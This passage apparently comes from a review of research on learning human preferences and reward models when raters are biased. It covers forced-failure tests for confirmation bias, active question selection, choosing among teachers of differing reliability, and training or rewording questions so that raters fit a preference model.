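Suppose the cook perceives every success correctly but mistakes 20% of failures for successes. Books with true success rates of 0.5 and 0.75 then seem to succeed at rates of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 and 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.8. A second cook is unbiased and has books that really do succeed at rates of 0.6 and 0.8. If the two cooks start with the same beliefs, their first choices have the same probabilities. Whichever book they choose, they have the same chance of recording a success, so their tallies have the same probability distribution. Their choices on every later evening therefore have the same probabilities too.

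This is Biechy and colleagues' non-identifiability theorem. The two cooks have the same probability of making any given sequence of choices, so no method that uses choices alone can do better than guessing which cook made them. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the cook is biased will still think so after a thousand dinners.

In this example the bias does little harm, because the better book still seems better. But if a user perceives 30% of successes and 80% of failures as successes, an option that succeeds 20% of the time will seem to succeed 70% of the time, and one that succeeds 80% of the time will seem to succeed only 40% of the time. The user will come to favour the worse option, and a system that copies those choices will recommend it.

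The theorem depends on the observer not knowing the true success rates. If the observer could test the recipes, it could rule out the world in which the books succeed at 0.6 and 0.8. In the paper's simulations, an observer who also saw the real outcomes learned to distinguish the two users.

### Forcing failures

Confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes. In the paper's model, the user recognizes every success but recognizes a failure with probability at most C × (1 − m)^p, where m is the success rate the user expects, and C and p set the strength of the bias. With C at 1 and p at 2, a user who expects an option to work half the time notices at most 25% of its failures, while a user who expects it to work 90% of the time notices at most 1%.

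Such a user can get stuck on a worse option, because each failure mistaken for a success raises the user's confidence and makes the next failure harder to notice. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the user's starting beliefs about the other options, the user has a positive probability of choosing a worse option forever. In a simulation with four options, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users got stuck on one that worked half the time, although another worked 80% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, the biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones by failing to choose the best option.

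*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer what people want when their mistakes fade as they learn. It proves guarantees for some methods and shows that none are possible for others. Waiting for mistakes to fade won't work for a user whose beliefs keep those mistakes from being corrected.

Biechy and colleagues' remedy uses that same protection. The observer makes the user choose one option several times in a row, makes it fail every time, and then lets the user choose freely. An unbiased user will have lost faith in the option and will probably choose something else, while a user with a strong confirmation bias will have seen the failures as successes and will probably choose it again. The observer classifies users who choose it again as biased.

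In the main simulation, the user began with a tally of five successes and one failure for the tested option, an expected success rate of 0.83. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user has a tally of 5 to 17 and expects a rate of 0.23. A biased user who perceives all 16 as successes has a tally of 21 to 1 and expects a rate of 0.95. The two competing options had expected rates of 0.33 and 0.38, so the next choice usually shows whether the user is biased. According to the theorem, a long enough block of failures makes the chance of error as small as the observer likes, provided the user is sure enough of the option beforehand.

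How sure the system can be depends on the strength of the bias, which must be very strong. The system can guarantee an error rate of at most 10% only if the paper's bound on the chance that the biased user ever notices a forced failure, in a block of any length, is about 1.7% or less. In the main simulation C was 0.01, so a user expecting a rate of 0.83 would notice about one failure in 3,600. Real people with a confirmation bias presumably notice far more.

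The test can also fail completely for a static bias. Suppose a cook misses 20% of successes but perceives every failure correctly. Books with true success rates of 0.5 and 0.75 then seem to succeed at rates of 0.4 and 0.6, so the observer cannot distinguish this cook from an unbiased one whose books really succeed at those rates. Spoiling a recipe doesn't help, however many times the observer repeats it, because both cooks perceive the failure and record it in the same way. The table gives the chance that each cook perceives a success.

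| Situation | Perceives 20% of failures as successes | Matching unbiased cook | Misses 20% of successes | Matching unbiased cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First book | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second book | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Forced failure | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Forced failures do break the match for the cook who perceives some failures as successes. In 20 forced failures, that cook perceives about four successes and the unbiased cook perceives none. But both may then abandon the book, so their choices may barely reveal the difference in their beliefs. The theorem also doesn't establish how long a test would take. Forced successes would break the match for the cook who misses successes, because the unbiased cook would perceive all of them and the biased cook only 80%. The observer therefore needs some idea of what kind of bias to look for in order to choose a useful test.

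### Simulations and a language model

Biechy and colleagues checked the non-identifiability theorem by training classifiers to tell simulated users with a static bias from their unbiased matches, based on their choices. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of 50% for histories of up to 800 choices. Since the theorem guarantees this result, the simulation mainly checks that the code matches the mathematics.

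The theorem gives only an upper limit on how long the test takes, so the simulations of forced failures are more informative. In them, the observer needed about 16 forced failures to classify 95% of users correctly, far fewer than the limit of 260. The test also worked for weaker biases than the theorem covers. With C at 3, where the user would notice about one failure in 12 at the start, it took 18 forced failures.

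The researchers then gave the histories to Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and asked it which users were biased. With choices alone, its accuracy was between 48.8% and 50.7%. Adding the outcomes that the observer had forced to fail raised accuracy to 68%. At best, the model's confidence score was higher for a randomly chosen biased user than for a randomly chosen unbiased one 92% of the time. The model could often rank users by how biased they looked, but its cutoff for classifying them as biased was in the wrong place.

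Qwen3-4B also played the user. The researchers gave it a track record for an option, showed it a failure and asked what had happened. It reported up to 35% of failures as successes when the track record was good, and it never misreported a success. This resembles confirmation bias, but with the best-fitting values, C = 36 and p = 1.17, the formula puts no limit on how many failures the user notices until the expected success rate passes about 95%. So the only bias the researchers measured rather than built into a simulation is too weak for the theorem's guarantee at any realistic level of confidence.

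### Testing people

To run this test on the cook, an assistant would have to ruin 16 dinners. Biechy and colleagues say that many failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice and could lead users to give up or stop trusting the system. Secretly changing the recipes would also deceive the cook. The researchers say fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, and any tests with people should have their consent, carry low stakes and use counter-evidence they can verify.

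A non-coercive version is meant to address part of this problem. The observer lets the user choose freely, but during a test period it makes the tested option fail whenever the user picks it. An unbiased user soon stops picking it, which ends the failures, while a biased user keeps picking it. In the main simulation, this version took 27 rounds, compared with 16 for the coercive one, but the average unbiased user had 9.6 forced failures instead of 16.1. With a weaker bias (C at 4), the non-coercive version didn't reach the target accuracy within 600 rounds, while the coercive one needed about 24 failures. The non-coercive version still relies on faked failures, so the objection about deception still applies.

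The observer can also mistake experience for bias. Someone with a tally of 50 successes and 10 failures expects a success rate of 0.83, the same as the user in the simulation. After 16 forced failures, that person, if unbiased, still expects a rate of 0.66, well above the alternatives, and will sensibly stay. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the observer knows the user's beliefs before the test starts. With real people, the observer would have to estimate those beliefs, and could label an experienced cook as biased for trusting a good book.

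Researchers also don't know whether forcing anything is necessary, because the non-identifiability theorem covers only static biases. Nobody has yet shown whether choices alone could reveal the confirmation bias in the paper's model. A bias that grows with confidence may leave a pattern over time that no unbiased user would produce.

### From bandit users to raters

A rater who compares two chatbot answers isn't a bandit learner. They usually don't find out whether their choice was right, and the observer can't make an answer fail. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a similar result for comparisons. In that paper's model, the log-odds of picking A (the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) are:

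log-odds = default + attention × reward gap

The default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. Attention is how much of the real difference between the answers the rater takes in. If A gets 52.5% of the choices, the log-odds are 0.1. That fits a reward gap of 0.1 with full attention (1 in the formula), a gap of 2 with attention of 0.05, or no gap and a default of 0.1. Raters can therefore split evenly because the two answers are about equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that few raters notice. Xing shows that choices alone cannot in general separate the reward, the attention and the default.

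Raters' choices can show that the standard model is wrong. Suppose raters compare each pair of three answers, A, B and C, 1,000 times. A beats B 525 times and C 525 times, while B beats C 622 times because C's flaw is easy to spot beside B. A wins both of its contests, but the standard model ranks B first because B has more total wins, 1,097 to A's 1,050. No set of scores, one per answer, can reproduce all three results, which suggests that attention varied between pairs. Xing found such inconsistencies, larger than chance would explain, in votes that people cast on language models at the website Chatbot Arena. The inconsistencies don't reveal their cause, since people's real preferences may also fail to form a single ranking.

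Extra kinds of data can help. In a separate dataset of visual comparisons, Xing found that people's response times gave information about the size of the gap that their choices didn't. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model that predicts both the average reward for each answer and how much that reward varies. Comparisons alone can't determine both numbers, but asking whether an answer clears each of two fixed standards can. For example, suppose the standards are at 0 and 1 on the reward scale, and an answer clears them 84% and 50% of the time. If its reward follows a bell curve, the average must be 1 and the standard deviation about 1. This method still wouldn't reveal a length bias, because the bias would make long answers more likely to clear both standards.

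To measure the effect of length, the developer needs a question that changes only length. If the raters in the rice example pick the correct answer 70% of the time once the wrong one is equally short, instead of 40%, the log-odds of a correct choice rise from −0.40 to 0.85, so the extra length had lowered them by 1.25. Collecting more ratings of the original pair could not have measured this effect. The developer still needs either a further question or a normative assumption to decide whether the effect is a bias or a wish for more detail.

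## Choosing what to ask and whom to ask

A developer who suspects that raters favour long answers can write a pair of equal length by hand for them to compare. When there are thousands of possible questions, a program has to choose among them. In active preference learning, the system picks each new question based on the answers raters have already given. Much of the research comes from robotics, where a person compares two possible robot movements, but the same mathematics applies to comparing two chatbot answers.

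### The question loop

The system starts with a set of hypotheses about what the person values and gives each one a probability. It calculates how much information each available question is expected to provide, asks the most informative one, updates the probabilities with the answer, and repeats. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) choose one question at a time because finding the best complete sequence is computationally intractable. They prove a bound on how much information this shortcut can lose.

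The quantity to maximise is the information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the rewards were known

Both terms are measured in bits. If a question has two possible answers and one of them has probability p, the uncertainty is −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p). This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.47 bits when p is 0.9, and zero when the answer is certain.

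Suppose a system thinks a rater in the rice example is equally likely to care mainly about accuracy or mainly about length. The system can show the rater a short correct answer, A, beside a long wrong one, B. A rater who cares mainly about accuracy would pick A with probability 0.9, and one who cares mainly about length would pick it with probability 0.1. The chance of A is therefore 0.5, which leaves the system with 1 bit of uncertainty about the rater's choice. If the system knew which the rater cared about, it would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty, because raters make random errors. The rater's choice would therefore give the system about 0.53 bits of information about what the rater cares about. If the rater picks A, the probability that they care mainly about accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

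Suppose the system shows two answers that are equally long and equally accurate. Either kind of rater would choose each answer half the time. Knowing the rewards would leave the uncertainty about the choice at 1 bit, so the information gain is zero. The information gain is also zero for a question that both kinds of rater would answer "A" 90% of the time.

Repeating a useful question yields less information. Once the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the chance of another A is 0.82 and the expected gain falls to 0.21 bits. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for example for the rater's time, and prove that the system should stop as soon as no question's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.25 bits, it would ask the rice question only once. *Beyond Labels* (2026) also weighs information against effort, for questions that ask people to rank several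 items or pick out an example.

### Questions people can answer

Before 2019, volume removal was a popular way of choosing questions. After each answer, the system multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis. This reduces the total across all hypotheses, and the system chooses the question it expects to reduce that total most.

In the rice example, an answer of A turns the two probabilities of 0.5 into 0.45 and 0.05. This removes half the total, and rescaling the rest to add up to 1 gives 0.9 and 0.1. With two equally good answers, the same step gives 0.25 and 0.25, which rescale to 0.5 and 0.5, so the answer provides no information. Both questions remove half the total, so volume removal scores them equally. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no question scores higher on this criterion than one with identical options. They argue that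 the method worked in practice only because the software searching for the best question usually got stuck on a more useful one.

Their example is a household robot that needs to know how fast to move, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Volume removal would have the robot ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. This question splits the range in half, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds. Information gain avoids such questions because the second term in the formula subtracts the person's own uncertainty. The best questions are ones where the system can't predict the answer but the person can give it easily.

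Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people who judged simulated driving and throwing, and 12 who judged a real robot arm reaching past obstacles. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. The researchers also compared the final results for driving and throwing, and people preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions.

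The researchers also tried adding an "about equal" option in simulations, which reduced the number of wrong answers. Their model sets a minimum difference in reward that a person can notice. If that minimum is 1 point on the reward scale and two options have the same reward, the simulated person answers "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time.

### Close calls

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, seem to recommend the opposite. They argue that near-ties, pairs of answers with almost the same reward, are the most informative for training a reward model. They want to predict the preferred answer correctly in every pair, so they focus on pairs where the prediction is still in doubt. If the estimated reward gap for a pair is 3, give or take 2, the better answer is already clear. If the estimated gap is 0.1, give or take 0.5,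 either answer could be better, even though the margin of error is smaller.

When two answers are close in quality, it takes many raters to identify the better one reliably. With a beta of 1 and a reward gap of 2, a majority of three raters is right about 96% of the time. With a gap of 0.2, each rater picks the better answer only 55% of the time, and it takes about 270 raters for the majority to be right 95% of the time. A system can reduce the number of raters needed by learning from other pairs with similar features.

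The argument assumes that answers follow the standard preference model, and a bias does the most harm when two options are nearly tied. A length bias that adds 0.3 to B reverses the ranking if A is better by 0.2, but not if A is better by 2.

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) accounts for some of this unreliability when choosing questions. Its model treats answers as less reliable when two items are nearly identical or entirely dissimilar. The standard model assumes that people choose reliably whenever the reward gap is large, so it can't represent the difficulty of comparing dissimilar items. The method then constructs questions that maximise information gain under the new model. It accounts for low-confidence answers but not for systematically biased ones.

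Choosing questions actively doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares an active method with random selection at the same budget, for language models that learn directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It notes that simple methods can be surprisingly competitive when the model has already learned a lot in pretraining. Zhao and Jun, however, report improvements over existing methods on real preference data. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) notes that when there are many features, information gain can favour questions on which the hypotheses disagree only because little data constrains them. In its simulations, noisier answers raised the number of questions needed but increased the relative benefit of choosing them actively.

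### Choosing questions when answers are biased

Some older methods discard every hypothesis that conflicts with any of a person's answers, so one biased answer can permanently eliminate the true hypothesis. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead only lowers the probability of such hypotheses. In the rice example, where the rater does care about accuracy, a mistaken B lowers the probability assigned to that hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.1, but two later choices of A raise it to 0.9. The method also plans several questions ahead by simulating possible sequences of questions and answers and exploring the promising ones further.

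Their approach tolerates occasional mistakes, but a bias produces the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the rater cares mainly about accuracy but is so swayed by length that they pick the short correct answer only 40% of the time. The system asks ten such questions and gets four As and six Bs. Each A multiplies the odds of the accuracy hypothesis by 9 and each B divides them by 9, so a system that started at even odds ends at 81 to 1 against it, giving the wrong hypothesis a probability of almost 99%.

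A system can do better if its hypotheses include the bias. The original rice question provides zero bits for telling a length bias from a real preference for B, because a rater with either one would pick A about 40% of the time. If B is shortened to the length of A, the biased rater picks A 70% of the time, while the rater who really prefers B still picks A 40% of the time. That question provides about 0.07 bits, and the system will choose it without any special instruction. The system would typically need about 25 such answers to reach 99% confidence. But the designer must have thought of length as a possible bias and know roughly how each kind of rater would respond.

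### Features that people neglect

Some researchers choose questions to account for people's limited attention, which can make their answers one-sided. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee might guide it carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to a person. The robot's software might then infer that distance to the person doesn't matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use follow-up comparisons to fill in what the teaching missed.

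In Merker and colleagues' setup, the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a movement such as its distance from the laptop or the tilt of the mug. To find the weights, the software first sorts the features into three groups: well taught, neglected and irrelevant. The researchers detect neglected features with a test from their earlier work, based on variance in the demonstrations. They detect irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple on the table, by asking a language model ten times whether the feature matters for the task and taking the majority answer.

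The sorted list determines the informed prior, which is the probabilities the software starts with before asking any questions. For well-taught features, the software keeps what it learned from the demonstrations. For neglected features, it discards that evidence and treats all weights as equally plausible. For irrelevant features, it assumes the weight is close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the software asks about them to maximise information gain.

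The usual approach, which Merker and colleagues take from *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), starts from everything the demonstrations seem to show, which can waste questions. In the earlier two-hypothesis example, if the demonstrations have lowered the probability of the true hypothesis to 0.1, one correct answer only brings it back to 0.5. The expected information from asking is also just 0.21 bits, compared with 0.53 bits if the hypotheses were equally likely, so the software may choose a different question first.

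The sorted list also supplies an explanation for the person. Before the comparisons, the robot names the neglected feature and adds: "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." A trajectory is the path the robot takes. To interpret the answers, the software gives each feature its own beta:

log-odds of picking A = sum over features of (beta × weight × difference between A and B)

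A beta of zero means that the respondent ignored the feature. Suppose that distance to another person and distance to a laptop each have a weight of 1, and that path A passes 1 unit farther from the other person but 2 units closer to the laptop than the alternative. With both betas at 1, the log-odds of choosing A are 1 − 2 = −1, and the respondent picks A 27% of the time. If the respondent looks only at the distance to the other person, the beta for laptop distance is zero, the log-odds are 1, and the respondent picks A 73% of the time.

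The software has to interpret that 73% correctly. If it assumed full attention and had the laptop's weight correctly set to 1, it would infer a weight of 3 for distance to the person, three times the true value. Merker and colleagues give every feature named in the explanation the same positive beta and all other features a beta of zero. This assumes that people consider only the features they are told to consider.

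### Results in simulation

Merker and colleagues simulated two tasks, carrying a utensil near a stove and carrying a coffee cup near a laptop. Each had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. A simulated person first gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two relevant features, then answered comparisons. The score was the true reward of the paths that the software ranked highest, scaled to the range of available rewards.

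The informed prior scored 13.0% higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of neglected features. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The averages are a better guide to what a designer could expect than this single best result.

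Adding explanations had mixed effects. With two neglected features, the informed prior did about as well with explanations as without them. With one neglected feature, its score with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. When the researchers added explanations to the standard method, its score levelled off below that of the version without them, even though the explanations named the right features.

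The simulated people ignored everything the explanation didn't mention, so their answers contained no information about trade-offs. Someone who looks only at the mug's distance from a person can show that more distance is better, but not how much closer to the laptop the mug should go in exchange. As answers accumulated, the estimated weight on the named feature grew, and because the method limits the overall size of the weights, the estimates for well-taught features shrank. Merker and colleagues suggest drawing the person's attention to more features as the software resolves each neglected one, but they haven't tested when or how quickly to do this.

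Mistakes in the sorted list also reduced the score. If the software wrongly lists a well-taught feature as neglected, it throws away good evidence and has to ask for it again.

### The study with people

Twelve people then answered comparison questions about the coffee task. The software used either the standard or the informed prior, and participants either did or didn't get an explanation. Everyone tried all four combinations, in varying order. In each combination, they answered ten questions after demonstrations that had neglected the laptop and ten after demonstrations that had neglected the person, making 80 questions each.

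Both the informed prior and the explanation significantly improved how well the software recovered the intended reward. Each alone helped about the same amount, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the comparison is stronger because each person tried every version.

Participants also found the questions easier to answer, and their purpose easier to understand, when the questions came with an explanation. With explanations, average workload on a scale from 0 to 100 fell from 24.7 to 17.6 with the standard prior and from 25.1 to 17.2 with the informed one. The informed prior by itself had no effect on workload. Explanations didn't significantly change whether people felt the questions covered what mattered, and participants showed no significant preference among the four versions.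 One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, the same trade-off problem that appeared in the simulations.

The explanations may have worked better with people than in the simulations because real participants didn't ignore the other features completely, but the study didn't measure this. The researchers also supplied the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when the software has to find them itself. The demonstrations came from a simulated teacher rather than from the participants.

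Participants also worked from four assigned goals, such as keeping the mug upright and staying away from the laptop, rather than from their own preferences. The researchers could then measure accuracy by scoring the software against those goals. But because the goals were assigned, the explanation only reminded people of something they already knew they should care about. If a rater has no settled view, telling them to focus on one feature could shape the preference that the instruction is supposed to reveal.

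### Choosing whom to ask

When several people can answer, the system can also choose whom to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found that a less reliable person is often more informative than the one who makes the fewest mistakes. They assume that the people answering, whom they call teachers, all share the same rewards and differ only in how reliable they are (beta).

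Suppose the system knows that A is better than B, but not whether the reward gap is 0.5 or 2. A teacher who never errs picks A every time in either case, so the system can't learn the size of the gap from the answers. A teacher with a beta of 1 picks A about 622 times in 1,000 if the gap is 0.5 and about 881 times if it is 2, so the system can infer how close the two options are from how often the teacher errs.

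The best teacher depends on what the system still needs to learn. The table gives the information gain from one answer, in bits, when the two possibilities in each column are equally likely.

| Teacher's beta | Is A better or worse? (gap of 1 or −1) | How much better is A? (gap of 0.5 or 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.039 |
| Never errs | 1 | 0 |

To find out which option is better, the system should ask the most reliable teacher, but to find out how much better, it does best here with the teacher whose beta is 1. A very unreliable teacher is of little use for either question.

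How strongly people prefer one option to another matters even to a developer who only wants a ranking, because options usually differ in more than one way. Barnett and colleagues simulated restaurant recommendations in which cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness each had a weight. Knowing that people like both cleanliness and spice isn't enough to choose between a cleaner restaurant and a spicier one.

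The simulation had 21 teachers, with betas evenly spaced from 0 to 4. Before each of 100 questions, the system calculated the expected accuracy of its estimate of the weights after an answer from each teacher, and asked the teacher with the highest expected accuracy. Over 100 runs, this worked better than always asking the most reliable teacher, picking one at random, or always asking one with a beta of 1. The system tended to ask teachers with high betas early on, when it was still finding out which options were better, and teachers with lower betas later.

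All of this requires the system to know each teacher's beta, because it can't work out both beta and the size of the gap from choices alone. If it assumed a beta of 1 for a teacher whose beta is 0.25, it would estimate the gap at a quarter of its true size. Barnett and colleagues take the betas as given and constant, and acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic biases. The system can use errors to estimate a gap only if they become less common as the gap grows. It can't learn the size of the gap from the errors of a rater who always picks the longer answer, because that rater makes the same choice however bad the longer answer is.

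### Systematic errors as information

A systematic bias can also be informative if it affects behaviour differently depending on what the person wants. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated a driver merging into another lane. With a planning horizon of seven steps, the driver behaved almost the same whether they cared a lot about speed or only a little. With a horizon of three steps, a driver who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, while the others merged normally. The driver had one of four equally likely sets of preferences, so identifying the right one took 2 bits of information. The short-sighted driver's behaviour provided about 1 bit, and the far-sighted driver's less than 0.01.

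The researchers simulated many other biases in small artificial tasks, including excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Nearly every type of bias, at some strength, made behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, as long as the system modelled the bias correctly. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but they didn't test this.

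When the system assumed random noise instead of the true bias, it often did worse than if it had kept its initial guess, as with the ten rice questions. An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, a system that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed only noise. In the driving example, the system would need to know that the driver was short-sighted, but not exactly how far ahead they looked. The researchers used simulated people throughout, because a real person's rewards aren't available to check the inferred ones against.

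## Changing the wording, the format and the rater's training

A designer can also keep the same two options and change the question. In the rice example, "Which answer is better?" leaves the rater to decide what "better" means. One rater may judge each answer by what it says, and another by what would happen to someone who relied on it. Software built on the assumption that everyone judges in the first way will misinterpret the second rater's choices, even if that rater makes no mistakes.

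Researchers who notice such a mismatch usually change the preference model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to get people to choose the way the model assumes.

### Two ways to judge the same path

Participants in their experiments watched a vehicle on a grid. Each move cost 1 point, a coin added 1, and reaching the goal added 50 and ended the trip. Each question showed two stretches of driving, usually three moves each, and the participant picked one.

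The most common preference model scores a stretch of driving by its partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected within it. An alternative scores it by regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible driving from the same starting point:

regret = best total available at the start − (reward collected on the path + best total still available at its end)

Suppose the goal is six moves away and coins disappear once collected. The best total from the start is 50 − 6, or 44.

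| | Path 1 | Path 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the vehicle does | Three moves away from the goal, collecting two coins | Three moves towards the goal |
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best total still available | 50 − 9 = 41 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Regret | 44 − (−1 + 41) = 4 | 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0 |

With a beta of 1, a rater who judges by partial return picks path 1 over path 2 about 88% of the time, while a rater who judges by regret picks it about 2% of the time.

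If the software assumes the wrong rule, it can learn a badly wrong reward from a sensible rater who makes no mistakes. For example, it might assume partial return while the rater keeps choosing path 2, which has three plain moves, over a path with three moves and two coins. The software can then fit those choices only by giving coins a negative value.

Earlier work that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite found that regret describes people's choices better than partial return does. But partial return is simpler to compute, and many existing methods rely on it, so a developer may prefer raters who use it.

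The study also covers a third rule, change in expected return. It adds the points collected to the best expected total at the end, then subtracts the best expected total at the start. Without chance events, this equals regret with the sign reversed, but the two differ when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a vehicle far from the goal enters a tunnel that leads to a random place and saves several moves on average. If the vehicle comes out even farther from the goal, its regret is zero because entering was a good decision, but its change in expected return is negative because the result was bad.

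In most RLHF for chatbots, raters judge single replies, for which these rules differ little. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to be most useful for training language models on longer sequences of decisions.

### Showing, training and rewording

All participants first learned the points and practised driving, so the researchers knew the correct reward. They could check how often each person's choices matched a rule, and whether software could recover the reward from the choices alone. They counted a learned reward as near-optimal if a vehicle following it scored above 0.9, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1.

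In the first experiment, the screen showed each path's partial return or its regret, while a control group saw only the paths. Nobody told participants to use the numbers. Each person answered 35 to 50 questions. A real developer could not show these numbers, because calculating them requires knowing the reward, so the experiment tests only whether people can be influenced at all.

In the second experiment, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised on 18 pairs of paths, 12 of them with feedback. They then judged 50 new pairs without help. A follow-up trained people on the delivery grid and tested them in a space game with different points.

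The third experiment changed only the wording. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups read either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage them to judge by partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage them to judge by regret. A follow-up added random tunnels and tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage judging by change in expected return. The researchers chose the wording for the main experiment by proposing questions and voting on them.

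| Intervention | Target rule | People (influenced / control) | Choices matching the rule, control | Choices matching the rule, influenced | Learned reward compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better, except equal with the most data |
| Show the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Train | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
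| Train | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Train, then switch games | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Train, then switch games | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Reword | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Reword | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Reword, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
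| Reword, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Showing people the numbers worked for both rules, as did training them within the same game. Rewording the question had a statistically significant effect on the match only for partial return. In the game with tunnels, the question meant to encourage change in expected return significantly moved answers towards regret instead.

The training results partly reflect wording too. People trained on partial return answered "which path has the highest score so far?", and people trained on regret answered a similar question about the biggest possible final score. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The experiment can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the new questions.

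### When better-matched answers did not help

Training people in partial return made their choices fit that rule much better, but the reward learned from those choices led to worse driving. The paper's conclusion says all the training improved the learned reward, but its summary of the results lists this case as a failure.

The likely cause is the choice of paths. If both paths have three moves, adding 2 points to the reward for every move raises both totals by 6 and leaves the comparison unchanged. The choices therefore can't show whether a move loses a point or earns one, even when raters follow the assumed rule. If the learned rewards give points for moving, the vehicle can score more by driving around forever than by reaching the goal. The software needs pairs in which one path ends sooner than the other. The researchers had generated most paths from random moves, and suspected that these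 included too few useful pairs of this kind. When they added 50 artificial pairs in which one path reached the goal early, the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving more often.

Training in regret had the opposite outcome in the space game. Participants' choices fit the rule no better, but the learned reward improved. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think participants were tired after learning a laborious calculation and then a second game. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to focus, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2. The regret group also felt less able to calculate their quantity, averaging 4.6 against the partial-return group's 6.0.

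Fatigue may well have contributed, but an average of 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group already followed regret in 73% of choices. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculating it.

All of these results are uncertain because the groups were small. The significance tests for training and rewording treat each answer as a separate observation, but each group had only nine or ten people, so one unusual person could affect dozens of observations. The comparisons of learned rewards come from reading graphs, without a statistical test. The researchers also excluded 19 of the 49 people in the main training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the main rewording experiment for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention, so the results describe people who understood the game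 well.

### Fitting people to the algorithm

These interventions fit people to software, which is the reverse of what RLHF is supposed to do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the interventions leave the person's underlying reward alone and change only how the person turns it into a choice. A survey does something similar when it asks for "income after tax" instead of "income", so that everyone reports the same quantity.

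In the three main experiments, each rule best fitted the choices of the group that the researchers had steered towards it. This also counters a narrower objection, that the interventions merely taught people the points more thoroughly. In that case, both rules should have best fitted the choices of the group that understood the points best.

The reply is convincing for the vehicle task, because someone who picks path 1 for its higher score so far still knows that the goal is worth 50. But the researchers had taught everyone what the reward was. Raters of chatbot answers bring their own values, and they may still be working some of them out as they rate. The study can't show that training would leave those values unchanged.

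Participants didn't always agree with the rule they learned. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained in partial return averaged 4.2, compared with 6.3 for people trained in regret. About three-quarters of the choices in the partial-return group still followed the rule. This does no harm if the software interprets the choices as answers about the score so far, but if a developer later reuses them as general preferences, they will seem to show that people like driving away from the goal to collect coins.

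A researcher could test the reply on real values by training one group of raters in each rule, interpreting each group's choices with the matching preference model, and comparing the two learned rewards. The rewards should agree if training doesn't change the raters' values and the questions contain enough information to recover the rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest using several rules because each can reveal something the others miss. For example, partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

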